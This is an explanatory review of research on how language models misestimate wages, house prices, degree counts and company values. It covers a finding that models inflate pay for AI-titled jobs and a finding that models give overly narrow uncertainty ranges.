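# Systematic Errors in Language Models' Estimates of Wages, Prices and Other Economic Quantities

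## What does it mean for a model's wage or price estimate to be distorted?

People use language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to estimate economic quantities like the salary for a job, the value of a house, the price to charge for a service, or the likely response of households to a new tax. Any of these estimates can be wrong. A model's estimates are distorted when the errors consistently go in one direction, for instance when the model overestimates pay for nearly every job, or gives a lower figure because the worker in the question has a woman's name.

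The best published usage data are about pay. *ChatGPT and the price of work* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that US users of consumer ChatGPT sent nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings in January and February 2026. That would be a little under 1% of all US traffic in July 2025, which OpenAI (2025) put at more than 330 million messages a day. Automated classifiers labeled 26.3% of the wage messages as pay calculations, such as turning an hourly rate into a yearly salary. Questions about a specific role accounted for 18.5%, entrepreneurship for 18.4%, a role at a particular company for 11.0%, and an occupation or career for 10.5%. Most of the rest concerned pay at a company or in an industry.

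Pay calculation needs only arithmetic. For any job, $29 an hour for 2,080 hours is $60,320 a year. The other questions need a number the user has not supplied, and they are more common where that number is hard to estimate. OpenAI found that, across broad occupational groups, the share of wage questions rose with the spread of pay within the group (correlation 0.69) and, less strongly, with the median wage (0.44). Where pay varies widely, a national average is a poor guide to what any one job pays.

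### How a model produces a number

Developers train a language model on a corpus, a very large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes corpora drawn from all over the internet. OpenAI lists web pages collected by its own crawler and data from third parties as sources for GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models. During training the model learns to predict the next piece of text. Whatever the corpus contains about pay and prices (job adverts, forum posts, official tables, property listings) has some effect on the model, but training does not give it a table of wages to look up.

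A model's training corpus stops at a cutoff date. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics released the official US wage figures for May 2025 about two weeks later, on 15 May 2026 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2026). The older GPT-5.4 has a cutoff of 31 August 2025 (OpenAI, *GPT-5.4*), so its corpus could include the May 2024 figures, which the Bureau released in April 2025 (*Occupational Employment and Wages*, 2025). The average US wage rose from $67,920 in May 2024 to $69,770 in May 2025. Even if a model reproduced the older figure exactly, it would be 2.7% too low as an estimate of the current wage.

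The prompt is the user's text plus any accompanying instructions or documents. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The model reads and writes numbers in the same way. Some model families use one token per digit, while the latest open GPT models and newer versions of Meta's Llama have tokens for chunks of up to three digits, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes. The digits 60000 therefore take five tokens in some models and two in others.

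Much of a number seems to be settled before the model produces its first digit. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave an older model, Llama-2-7B, sequences of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained small auxiliary networks to predict those continuations from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. The networks identified the order of magnitude with more than 90% accuracy and also recovered how widely the 100 answers spread. The sequences were artificial curves, not salaries, but the same applies to salary estimates. The model holds a range of plausible values, and the figure it gives is one draw from that range, so a user who asks the same question twice may get $58,000 and then $63,000.

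A model with a search tool, or with the relevant table in its prompt, can look up a published figure instead of estimating it. Estimating means producing the figure from what the model learned in training. Success at lookup is weak evidence of skill at estimation, so it matters a great deal which one a test's instructions call for. OpenAI told GPT-5.4 to use an official source in its accuracy test, so the test mainly measured lookup. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested estimation, because its 11 models had no access to search or other tools.

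Ordinary conversations often mix published figures with estimates. One of the sample exchanges that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its report concerns an assistant store manager at a large Chicago retailer. The answer gives a local benchmark of $48,530 for supervisors of retail sales workers, then suggests that this job should pay somewhere near it. The benchmark can come from a table, but going from supervisors in general to one job at one employer requires an estimate, even though the answer presents both in the same paragraph with equal confidence.

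### Random error, level error and counterfactual gap

Measuring an error requires a reference value, the measured or recorded figure against which to compare the estimate. The basic quantity is then

signed percentage error = 100 × (estimate − reference value) / reference value

and a positive result means that the estimate is too high. Three further quantities describe how a model misses:

- random error = one estimate − the average of many estimates from the same prompt
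- level error = the average signed percentage error over a set of estimates
- counterfactual gap = the estimate from one prompt − the estimate from a prompt that differs in a single detail

Suppose a job pays exactly $60,000 to every man and woman who does it, and half of the questions put to the model are about men and half are about women.

| | Estimates | Level error | Counterfactual gap | Average size of miss |
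|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $66,000 for everyone | +10% | none | 10% |
| Model B | $63,000 for men, $57,000 for women | 0% | $6,000 | 5% |
| Model C | $54,000, $63,000, $60,000, $66,000 and $57,000 in five runs, for either sex | 0% | none, on average | 6% |

The last column measures error without regard to direction, as many accuracy scores do. Model B scores best on it, so a buyer who compared the models on average accuracy alone would choose Model B, even though it is the only one of the three that treats men and women differently.

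A level error depends on both the model and the set of cases. Model B's level error is zero partly because of how many of the questions concern men. If four in five did, the same behaviour would produce a level error of +3%, because fewer low estimates would offset the high ones.

Repetition helps only with Model C. The average of 25 runs varies about a fifth as much as a single run, so a user can get close to $60,000 by averaging enough answers. Model A returns $66,000 every time. Most people ask only once, though, and Model C's scatter can hurt them. A worker who happens to get $54,000 may ask for too little. Scatter can also look like discrimination. One run about a man and one about a woman might give $66,000 and $54,000, a difference twice the size of Model B's gap, even though Model C has no gap on average. A matched-prompt audit, which changes one detail of a prompt and holds the rest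 fixed, therefore has to repeat each prompt or suppress the randomness. Trabelsi and colleagues suppressed it as far as they could, with a setting that makes the model take the most probable token at each step.

Their study measured both level errors and a counterfactual gap. The models estimated salaries for 2,004 US job records, half with titles related to artificial intelligence and half with closely matched titles unrelated to it. The estimates were 11.03% above the recorded wages for the AI jobs and 3.51% above them for the others. The researchers then swapped the titles in 495 matched pairs, leaving occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions unchanged. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.17%.

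Matched prompts made it possible to find that gap without a reference value. But the gap alone is not enough to tell which of the two estimates is wrong, since nobody has recorded what a job would have paid under a title it never had. Part of the gap may not be error. In the same pairs, the recorded wages of the AI jobs were 2.66% higher, so a careful human estimator would have shown a small gap too, and only the excess needs explaining.

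### What counts as the true figure

Unlike the invented job, which had one true wage, a real job has several, and a model's estimate can match one of them exactly but differ from another by a third.

The usual reference for US wages is the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS), a survey of employers that the Bureau of Labor Statistics runs with state agencies. It samples 1.1 million workplaces over three years and covers about 830 occupations nationally, in the states and in some 530 smaller areas. Its wage figures include base pay, tips, commissions and production bonuses, but not overtime, shift differentials or other bonuses. About a third of the sampled workplaces do not respond, and statisticians fill in their data from similar workplaces that did, so the official figure is also an estimate, though a far better grounded one than a chatbot's.

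OEWS publishes both means and medians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* defines the mean as total wages divided by the number of employees. The median separates the better-paid half of employees from the worse-paid half. High earners pull the mean up. Across all occupations in May 2025, the mean was $33.54 an hour and the median was $24.51, so a model that gave the exact mean to someone who wanted the median would be 37% too high. The difference is about 28% for general and operations managers and about 8% for human resources specialists. The two measures are easy to confuse. OpenAI's report says that the company scored GPT-5.4 against mean wages, but its announcement, *Equipping workers with insights about compensation* (2026), calls them medians.

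Geography matters as much. Registered nurses earned $101,420 on average nationally, but $150,280 in California and roughly $77,000 in Alabama. The national mean is correct for the country as a whole, but as an estimate of average state pay it is 33% too low for California and about 32% too high for Alabama.

Advertised pay also differs from pay in official statistics. *Online Job Posts Contain Very Little Wage Information* compared US job posts with official data and found posted wages 40% higher in low-wage occupations and 20% lower in high-wage ones. Judged against the official data, a model that reproduced the advertised wages would appear to overestimate pay in low-wage occupations and underestimate it in high-wage ones. The size of these gaps may have changed since, because only 14% of the posts in that study gave any pay information, whereas OpenAI cites a count by the job site Indeed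 of 57.8% in September 2024. Adverts also describe a different group of workers. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, notes that its own wage tracker covers jobs on offer, while the official measures of wage growth follow people already in work.

Some wage records give a legal floor. According to the Department of Labor's *Prevailing Wages*, the prevailing wage is the average pay of similar workers in the same occupation and area, and US employers who sponsor foreign workers must generally pay at least that much. Under the H-1B visa for skilled workers, they must pay the prevailing wage or what they pay comparable staff, whichever is higher. Trabelsi and colleagues used prevailing wages as their reference, so an estimate above the reference may be a correct estimate of the salary. If employers pay AI specialists further above the floor than they pay other staff in the same occupation,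 part of the apparent excess for AI jobs would be accurate too. The title swap still shows that the models respond strongly to the title, but it is less certain how much of that response is a mistake about actual pay.

The Current Population Survey, a household survey, comes closer to measuring what workers actually receive. Its earnings figures include usual overtime, and its main published series is a median for full-time workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about earnings data from the Current Population Survey*. It also breaks earnings down by workers' characteristics, which OEWS cannot do because it collects no data on age, race or sex. OEWS also doesn't cover the self-employed or publish pay at named companies, so it has no direct figure for checking answers to questions about entrepreneurship or about a role at a particular company, which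 together make up nearly three in ten of the wage messages to ChatGPT.

House prices raise the same difficulty, since an asking price is not a sale price. Redfin's *Homebuyers Are Scoring the Biggest Discounts in 13 Years* (2026) reports that 62.2% of US homes sold in 2025 went for less than the original asking price and 22.8% for more, with an average discount of 3.8% over all sales. Buyers in West Palm Beach, Florida, paid an average of 9.3% below the asking price, while buyers in San Francisco paid 3.8% above it. A model that had learned asking prices perfectly would therefore overestimate sale prices by about 10% in West Palm Beach and underestimate them by about 4% in San Francisco, and an auditor could easily mistake these errors for a prejudice about places.

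An estimate that matches the right reference value may still not serve the person who asked for it. If men in the invented example really did earn $63,000 on average and women $57,000, Model B's estimates would correctly describe the labour market for both groups. But if a woman asked what salary to request and got the answer $57,000, when an equally qualified man would get $63,000, the advice could help keep that difference in place.

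## How accurate are wage estimates, and which way do they miss?

Two tests from 2026 had very different results. In a test by OpenAI, GPT-5.4 came within 0.1% of official US wages on average. In the study by Trabelsi and colleagues, 11 models put the pay of AI jobs 11% above the recorded wages. The results differ mainly because GPT-5.4 could look the wages up, whereas the other models had to estimate them.

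### Official wages with a source to hand

OpenAI presents its test, WorkerBench, as the start of a project to evaluate ChatGPT on tasks that matter to workers. The company took detailed occupations for which OEWS publishes an annual wage and asked GPT-5.4 for each one's mean US wage in 2024. It told the model to use an official source and to return the wage, the year and the source in a fixed format.

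The mean absolute error, the average size of a miss regardless of direction, was $101, or 0.1%. The mean bias, in which overestimates and underestimates offset each other, was $37. OpenAI found that 99.8% of the estimates were within 10% of the reference value, and the same share were within 20%.

If those two shares are equal, hardly any estimate missed by between 10% and 20%. Nearly all were almost exact, and one or two occupations were off by more than 20%. Someone who copies figures from a table and occasionally reads the wrong row would make errors like these, whereas an estimator's errors would become gradually less common as they got larger. One or two large misses may account for much of the average. Over 800 occupations, an average of $101 adds up to $80,800, and a single miss of $40,000 would be about half of that. OpenAI describes the result as agreement with the Bureau of Labor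 Statistics' published figures and calls ChatGPT a wage "look-up layer".

The reference was mean wages according to the report, but median wages according to OpenAI's announcement. The announcement is probably mistaken. The prompt asked for means, and mean and median wages differ too much for a model that returned means to have come within 0.1% of the medians.

The lack of local results is a bigger problem. Both documents describe a comparison at metropolitan and national level, but the report gives only national figures and lists local labour markets among its limitations. The list also includes pay at particular firms, bonuses, overtime, equity, benefits and differences by experience, which OpenAI concedes are often what workers care about most. In March 2026 the company said its next steps were geography, firm, level and pay structure, but it does not appear to have published any WorkerBench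 results since.

In one of the report's invented sample exchanges, a nursing assistant in Houston with about a year of experience asks for a realistic pay figure. The answer gives the local benchmark for all nursing assistants, $36,940, and recommends it as a realistic anchor. If nursing assistants earn less than that in their first years, the recommended figure is too high even though the published benchmark is correct, and a test like WorkerBench would count the answer as a success.

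### Salaries without a source

Trabelsi and colleagues took their cases from the applications that US employers file with the Department of Labor to hire workers on H-1B visas. They used certified applications for full-time jobs from fiscal years 2023 to 2025. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored every job title from 0 to 100 for how clearly it indicated work on AI. The researchers counted titles with scores of at least 70 as AI and those with scores of at most 30 as non-AI, and dropped the rest.

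A human expert who saw only the titles agreed with 190 of 200 of the model's labels. In nine of the ten disagreements, the model had labelled a title as AI and the expert had not. These errors put some ordinary jobs into the AI group, which probably makes the measured difference slightly too small.

The researchers then matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and prevailing-wage level, a grade that reflects the skill and experience a job requires. This gave 1,002 jobs of each kind in 655 groups. The prompt contained the job title, occupation, city and state, industry code, year and number of positions, but not the employer's name or the wage level. The model had to reply with a single whole number.

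The average error was +11.03% for AI jobs and +3.51% for other jobs, a difference of 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81). The difference was positive for all 11 models. It was by far the largest for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, at 18.9 points, and averaged 6.4 points across the other ten. One of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, also labelled the job titles, but excluding its estimates changed the overall difference only slightly, to 7.71 points.

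To find out how much the title itself contributed, Trabelsi and colleagues used the 495 groups that contained exactly one job of each kind. They combined both titles with both sets of job details, which made four prompts per pair. For each set of details they calculated

r = estimate with the AI title / estimate with the non-AI title

and averaged the logarithms of these ratios before converting the result back to a percentage. Logarithms treat proportional rises and falls alike. A doubling and a halving average out to no change, whereas the plain average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25.

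The average ratio was 1.1017, a rise of 10.17%. It was similar for the seven open-weight models, which anyone can download (10.54%), and the four closed ones (9.54%). The recorded wages of the AI jobs in these pairs were 2.66% higher, so the models' response exceeded the recorded premium by

1.1017 / 1.0266 − 1 ≈ 7.32%

Suppose a model estimates a wage of $120,000 for a job with the non-AI title. With the AI title, it would estimate about $132,200. If the estimate had risen in line with the recorded wages, it would have been about $123,200, so roughly $9,000 of the increase is excess.

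The 7.32% excess and the 7.52-point difference largely measure the same thing, so they are not two independent findings. Matching had already made the prompts for the two kinds of job nearly identical except for the title, the city and the number of positions. The swap shows that the city and the number of positions don't explain the difference.

An AI title moves a model's wage estimate by about 10%, which is large enough to affect a decision about a job. OpenAI's report cites research by Jäger and colleagues (2024) on what workers believe they could earn elsewhere. In its main example, changing jobs would also have altered workers' pay by about 10%, but they expected a change of about 1%.

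### The prevailing wage as a reference value

The prevailing wage is a legal minimum, so the positive errors do not necessarily mean that models overestimate what these jobs pay. If employers pay 10% above that minimum on average, estimates 3.51% above it are about 6% below actual pay, and estimates 11.03% above it are only about 1% above actual pay.

Trabelsi and colleagues argue that their comparison allows for any real advantage of AI jobs, because it measures both groups against recorded wages. This holds if employers pay above the prevailing wage, which is a minimum, by the same proportion in both groups. But a machine-learning engineer and a much lower-paid software developer may well have the same prevailing wage if their jobs share an occupation code, a city and a wage level. Some of the recorded 2.66% premium may come from location, since the researchers matched jobs by state and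 AI jobs may cluster in expensive cities.

The size of the excess therefore depends on the actual pay premium for an AI title, which the study did not measure. If that premium were 5%, the excess would fall from 7.32% to 4.9%. If it were 10.17%, there would be no excess.

The visa filings also record the pay that the employer states for the job, and the researchers kept only filings that gave it as a single figure instead of a range. Scoring the same estimates against this stated pay would show how much of the apparent error comes from the choice of reference.

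The swap also replaced the whole title, and two titles within one occupation can differ in seniority or specialty as well as in their connection with AI. A model that isn't given the wage level may infer seniority from the title. Trabelsi and colleagues would have preferred to change only the word "AI" but found too few pairs of titles that differed only in that word, so it is unclear which part of the title affects the estimate.

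The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning, the working-out that many current models do before they answer, or set it to the minimum, so their results describe a model's immediate answer. Evidence on another quantity suggests that more reasoning would not have fixed the errors. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the populations of 30 census tracts, areas about the size of a neighbourhood, in Cook County, Illinois. The median error of GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, was 15.0% with low reasoning effort, 19.1% with medium and 14.7% with high. More reasoning made the answers more repeatable but not clearly more accurate.

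### Degrees awarded

Trabelsi and colleagues also asked the same 11 models how many degrees and other credentials a college programme awarded in a given year, a number that colleges simply count and that has no legal minimum. The models received a description of the programme and the college, along with the previous year's number. Half of the 608 cases were AI programmes, and half came from 15 neighbouring fields such as computer science, programming and cybersecurity.

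In 209 of the cases the programme had awarded nothing, which makes an ordinary percentage error impossible to calculate. The researchers therefore used

error = log((1 + estimate) / (1 + actual number))

and compared AI programmes with similar programmes in the other fields. The ratio inside the logarithm was 28.47% higher for AI programmes (95% confidence interval 12.80% to 46.32%). Against computer science alone it was 38.94% higher, though only 84 cases remained in that comparison.

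The 28% is measured on a scale that adds one to each count, so it is not the percentage by which the models overestimated the number of degrees. If a programme awards three degrees and the model estimates four, the ratio is 5/4, an overestimate of 25% on this scale. In small programmes, one or two graduates can account for the whole effect.

New programmes seem to explain part of the difference. Among programmes with a record for the previous year, it fell to 14.57%, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the three years studied, 2024. The degree estimates suggest that models favour AI in numbers other than pay, but the evidence is weaker than for salaries.

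The models also differ in where they lean most, as these results show:

| Model | Salary error, AI minus non-AI (percentage points) | Relative overestimate of degrees from AI programmes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +18.9 | +25.7% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | +8.8 | +73.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | +8.1 | +8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +8.0 | +91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +7.4 | +11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | +5.9 | +9.9% |
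| Gemma-4-31B | +5.8 | +22.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | +5.6 | +7.4% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | +5.0 | +22.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +4.6 | +54.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +4.6 | +13.1% |

All 11 salary differences are statistically significant, but only six of the degree differences are. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest difference for degrees but a typical one for salaries, so testing a model on one quantity does little to predict how it will do on another.

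### Other occupations and countries

Visa filings cover a narrow part of the labour market, and few researchers have compared unaided estimates with official wages for the rest of it. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to doing so for the United States. The researchers had four older models (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium) invent profiles of workers in 41 occupations, each with a salary. DeepSeek wrote 1,000 profiles per occupation and the other three wrote 10,000. They then compared the median salary in the profiles with official median earnings.

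The models ranked the occupations by salary in roughly the right order, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. Rank correlation does not measure whether the amounts are right, because it would stay the same if a model doubled every salary. The amounts were far too high at the top of the pay scale. GPT-4's median for chief executives was 132% above the official figure, and Gemini's was 1,425% above it, or about 15 times as high.

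The task probably explains part of this. A model asked to invent a chief executive may describe the head of a large corporation, while the official category also includes people who run small firms. Invented profiles are still risky to use as data. Models also give high figures outside salaried jobs, setting freelance rates above human ones, as a later section describes.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Pham, Nguyen and El-Haj (2026), in *VietJobs*, collected 48,092 Vietnamese job adverts, 71.5% of which stated a salary. They gave ten small open models the title, location, contract type and required experience from an advert and asked for the monthly pay. Their main measure was

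R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of actual salaries from their mean)

A perfect estimator scores 1. One that gives the average salary for every advert scores 0, and anything worse is negative.

Nine of the models returned usable numbers, and eight of those had an R² below zero. The best, a version of Llama adapted to Southeast Asian languages, scored 0.07. Because R² squares the errors, a few very large ones can sharply lower a score, and the advertised wages ranged from 1 million to 500 million dong a month. The scores do not show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

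These models are much weaker than the ones behind today's leading chatbots, so the scores are weak evidence of how current products perform. But model quality was not the only limit. Even after Pham and colleagues trained the models on Vietnamese job adverts, the best score was 0.23. The job title, place and experience requirement in an advert may leave much of the variation in pay unexplained, in which case a stronger model with the same information would also score poorly.

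That study used advertised pay as its reference, and the relation between advertised and actual pay can change over time. For the United States, *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus* (2025) still finds the gaps between advertised and official wages described earlier, but recent adverts appear to be closer to the official figures. A model's score against adverts could therefore depend on the year the adverts come from.

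The wording of the question can also affect the estimates. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) examines how much compensation five models accept for people's time in 193 countries. Mistral-Large-3 gave between $9 and $18, depending on the continent, with two versions of the prompt, but with a third it gave $25, the highest amount possible, for every country. WorkerBench and the salary experiment by Trabelsi and colleagues each used a single wording, so their error figures might have been different with another.

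### Local pay

Local and entry-level wages matter most to many workers, but nobody seems to have published a test comparing unaided estimates of either with official figures. Population estimates offer a rough parallel, and they show how differently a model can perform when it estimates a figure instead of looking it up. When Shah and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, the model used in WorkerBench, to estimate the populations of census tracts without a source, its median error was 16.7%.

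In a larger experiment with 300 tracts, Shah and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and two newer OpenAI models gave the exact 2020 population of Cook County in every run. For individual tracts, at most 3 of about 890 answers per model matched the census count. The models could recall the prominent county figure but had to estimate the tract figures, even though the Census Bureau publishes both.

Wages probably follow the same pattern. The national average wage for nurses appears on many web pages. But about 830 occupations in some 530 local areas make more than 400,000 possible combinations, and most of them hardly appear outside the official tables. A model may therefore give an accurate national wage for an occupation but a poor estimate of its wage in a small city.

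The models also consistently overestimated the populations of small areas and underestimated those of large ones. Shah and colleagues found that when one area had ten times the population of another, GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates for the two typically differed by a factor of about four, and Grok 4.7's by a factor of 2.2. A model can make this kind of error and still have a level error close to zero.

If GPT-6.1 Sol started from the correct national average of $101,420 and compressed differences in nurses' pay between states to the same degree, it would estimate about $128,000 for California, 15% below the official figure of $150,280. For Alabama, it would estimate about $86,000, 12% above the official figure of roughly $77,000.

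## How well do models value property and project costs, and do they know how unsure they are?

A model has to estimate the value of a particular house because no official table lists it, but the estimate can be checked against the eventual sale price. When given a few comparable homes in the prompt, models from 2024 came fairly close to dedicated valuation software in three of the four housing markets one team tested. The ranges they put around their estimates were far too narrow, and ranges from newer models are still too narrow. There is almost no evidence on whether models tend to overestimate or underestimate the costs of construction and software projects.

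### House prices in four markets

Geerts, Reusens and colleagues (2025), in *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal*, asked three models to price 1,000 homes in each of four places: King County (Washington, US), Flanders, Barcelona and Beijing. The reference values were recorded sale prices, except in Barcelona, where they were asking prices. The records range from 2014 to 2023.

The researchers compared twelve versions of the prompt, all of which described the home and gave its address and coordinates. The simplest contained nothing more. Others added a short report on the housing market, the prices of three or ten other homes, or both. These other homes were either nearby or similar in features such as size, and one version used five of each.

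That mixed set of ten examples worked best on average. It produced these errors, measured without regard to direction:

| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.6% | 31.7% | 18.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.1% | 34.4% | 18.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0% | 45.1% | 33.8% | 40.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 21.1% | 32.1% | 26.4% | 38.1% |
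| LightGBM | 13.8% | 26.3% | 15.6% | 10.6% |
| LightGBM without coordinates | 23.9% | 31.4% | 19.4% | 24.3% |

The nearest-neighbours method interpolates between the prices of ten example homes. The two larger language models clearly beat it in King County and Barcelona, so they were doing more than averaging the examples. LightGBM, a conventional machine-learning program, beat both models in every market, but it was trained on about 13,000 to 174,000 homes per market, while the language models were given ten examples.

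Prompts without examples generally gave the worst estimates, and ten examples usually worked better than three. Market reports helped most in Beijing, where they were monthly and specific to the city. Quarterly national reports improved estimates little for Flanders or Barcelona. In King County, a prompt with a market report and ten nearby homes reduced the error to 13.9%, matching LightGBM. That was the best of twelve prompts for the county, so luck may have contributed. The King County data are also public on Kaggle, so the models may have been trained on some of the prices.

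Geerts and colleagues then asked the models which five features had mattered most. GPT-4o-mini mostly named the same physical features that drove LightGBM's predictions, such as size. But LightGBM also relied heavily on coordinates, which GPT-4o-mini left out of its top five everywhere except Barcelona. In Beijing, GPT-4o-mini also left out the date of sale. The researchers warn that a model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong, but the error figures are consistent with this one. Without coordinates, LightGBM did about as well as GPT-4o-mini in Flanders and Barcelona, and worse in King County.

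### The direction of the errors

The study doesn't report whether estimates were too high or too low, but in Beijing most of the errors must have been in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini missed by 41% on average, but the standard deviation of its percentage errors was 11 points. If overestimates and underestimates had cancelled out, the standard deviation would have been at least 41 points. The nearest-neighbours method shows the same pattern, which suggests that the example homes caused the errors. If those homes sold before prices rose, any method that relied on them would give estimates that were too low. Adding a market report, which contains news of recent price changes, reduced Llama 3.1 70B's error from 40.2% to 33.2%.

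A much larger study, *Generative AI and Price Discrimination in the Housing Market* by Tanlamai, Khern-am-nuai and Cohen, did measure the direction of the errors. It compared model estimates with the asking prices of 284,749 US properties listed in August and September 2023. The prompt told GPT-4o to act as a realtor and use its knowledge of the neighbourhood's demographics, without going online. It supplied the ZIP code, the home's features, school ratings and environmental risks, but no example prices. Three other models priced a random tenth of the homes.

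The researchers fitted a regression to the logarithm of price, which separates the effect of the model from the effects of the home and its location. The paper's *Online Appendix* gives the coefficients. Converted to percentages, they put the models' estimates this far from asking prices:

| Model | White-dominant areas | Other areas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −13.8% | −6.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −16.3% | −9.6% |
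| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −14.3% | +8.1% |
| GPT-3.5, adjusted for later price rises | −18.6% | −11.9% |

Discounts from the asking price are probably too small to explain these results, because Redfin's average discount of 3.8% would still leave GPT-4o's estimates about 10% too low in white-dominant areas. Part of GPT-3.5's error came from old data, as its training stopped in September 2021. Before the adjustment, its estimates in white-dominant areas were 31.5% below asking prices.

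Tanlamai and colleagues focused on the price gap between white-dominant areas and other areas. Sellers asked about 20% less for comparable homes outside white-dominant areas. GPT-4o's estimates were about 13% lower there, which narrows the gap by more than a third. (McGill University's *New AAAI research examines AI's impact on people, platforms and markets* gives the reduction as 8.7%, but this figure appears to be how much GPT-4o raised prices outside white-dominant areas relative to prices inside them.) With Gemini, the gap almost disappeared.

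The researchers conclude that generative AI can help reduce price discrimination. But GPT-4o narrowed the price gap between white-dominant areas and other areas by underestimating asking prices more in the white-dominant ones. Whether that is an error or an improvement depends on how much of the gap in asking prices is due to discrimination, which can't be determined from the estimates.

Conventional valuation programs trained on the same listings reproduced more of the gap than GPT-4o did. One that the researchers designed for fairness narrowed the gap more than GPT-4o did, but its prices in white-dominant areas were about 48% below asking prices. Conventional programs can also introduce bias. *Machine Learning Fairness in House Price Prediction* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025) found varying degrees of racial and ethnic bias in six conventional models' predictions of price changes in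 San Antonio, although the actual changes showed little.

A low estimate can cost a seller money. An error of −13.8% on a house with an asking price of $400,000 is about $55,000. To test whether owners follow such estimates, Tanlamai and colleagues asked 120 people to price five homes, showed them GPT-4o's estimates and let them revise. Among first guesses no higher than the model's estimate, the average rose from about $397,000 to $703,000 after revision. Among higher first guesses, the average fell from about $1.18 million to $415,000, though that change was only weakly significant and a few extreme guesses may account for much of it. The study had no comparison group that revised without seeing an estimate. The participants also had little other information, and an owner who knows the street might revise less.

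Other models and goods do not all err in the same direction. In *Best LLM at Predicting Car Auctions*, an informal test by the newsletter eventwaves, GPT-5.5 consistently overestimated sale prices, especially for cheaper cars, while Grok 4.3 consistently underestimated them.

### Companies and projects

*MacroLens* (2026) compares language models with conventional statistical methods on several valuation tasks. The language models, which were given no examples, were better than the statistical methods at estimating rents but worse at estimating house sale prices and company values.

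The models' errors in valuing companies depended on what the prompt contained. When GPT-5.1 had only a share's trading history, its median error on one task was 366.5%. An estimate cannot be more than 100% too low unless it is negative, so at least half of its estimates must have been more than four times the true value. Adding the company's financial fundamentals cut the median error to 77.1%. On another task, the same addition cut Gemini 3 Flash's median error from 178.4% to 62.4%. Errors below 100% can be overestimates or underestimates, so these lower medians don't show whether the models still tended to guess too high. Adding extracts from company filings did not consistently reduce errors further.

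Researchers have barely begun to measure models' errors in estimating project costs. *CEQuest* (2025), which tests models on reading construction drawings and on estimation tasks, notes a lack of benchmarks and public datasets for such work. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) covers 16 real software projects, but story points are unitless ratings of a task's effort relative to other tasks, so errors in them don't translate into budget errors.

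*Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes the one case where the direction of error is clear, and it includes both an overestimate and an underestimate. A model drafted planning documents for a system that a buyer would procure as a fleet. It put the cost of one unit above that of an F-35 fighter jet, a figure more like the cost of developing the whole system. Its estimate for owning and operating the entire fleet was far too low, a fraction of its own figure for unit development. A single exercise cannot establish a tendency, but it shows that a model's cost figures can be inconsistent with one another as well as wrong. No study seems to have compared a large set of model estimates with the final costs of building or software projects. The section on policy analysis covers estimates of how long tasks take, which feed into some productivity figures.

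### Ranges around a price

Someone who wants to know how far to trust an estimate can ask for a range as well. A 90% range should contain the true value nine times out of ten. The test is coverage:

coverage = number of ranges that contain the true value / number of ranges

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated and actual uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for the sale prices of 100 houses. About 90 of the prices should fall inside the ranges. If only 60 do, coverage is 60%, and the model is overconfident because its ranges are too narrow. A model whose ranges are too wide is underconfident.

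After each price estimate, Geerts and colleagues asked for a 90% range. Coverage was:

| Method | King County | Flanders | Barcelona | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.5% | 25.8% | 40.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.5% | 51.4% | 64.0% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39.6% | 36.7% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| LightGBM | 90.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

GPT-4o-mini was one of the two most accurate of the three language models, but it had the lowest coverage in every market. Its ranges in King County were $98,319 wide on average, compared with $316,293 for LightGBM. The width of LightGBM's ranges is set using homes with known prices, a procedure explained in the section on corrections. In Beijing, nearly all of the estimates were wrong by a similar proportion, so a narrow range around them almost never included the sale price.

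### Stating a whole probability distribution

A range doesn't show which values inside it are most likely. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) instead asked models for a full probability distribution for each of 178 quantities. Of these, 43 were about pay (from Glassdoor job listings), 61 about company finance (from the PitchBook database) and 74 about health (from a US national survey).

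The quantities were averages over groups that the researchers defined with up to three randomly chosen conditions, for example the average funding raised by non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees. These averages are easy to calculate from the data but unlikely to appear in a training corpus, so the test measures estimation rather than recall.

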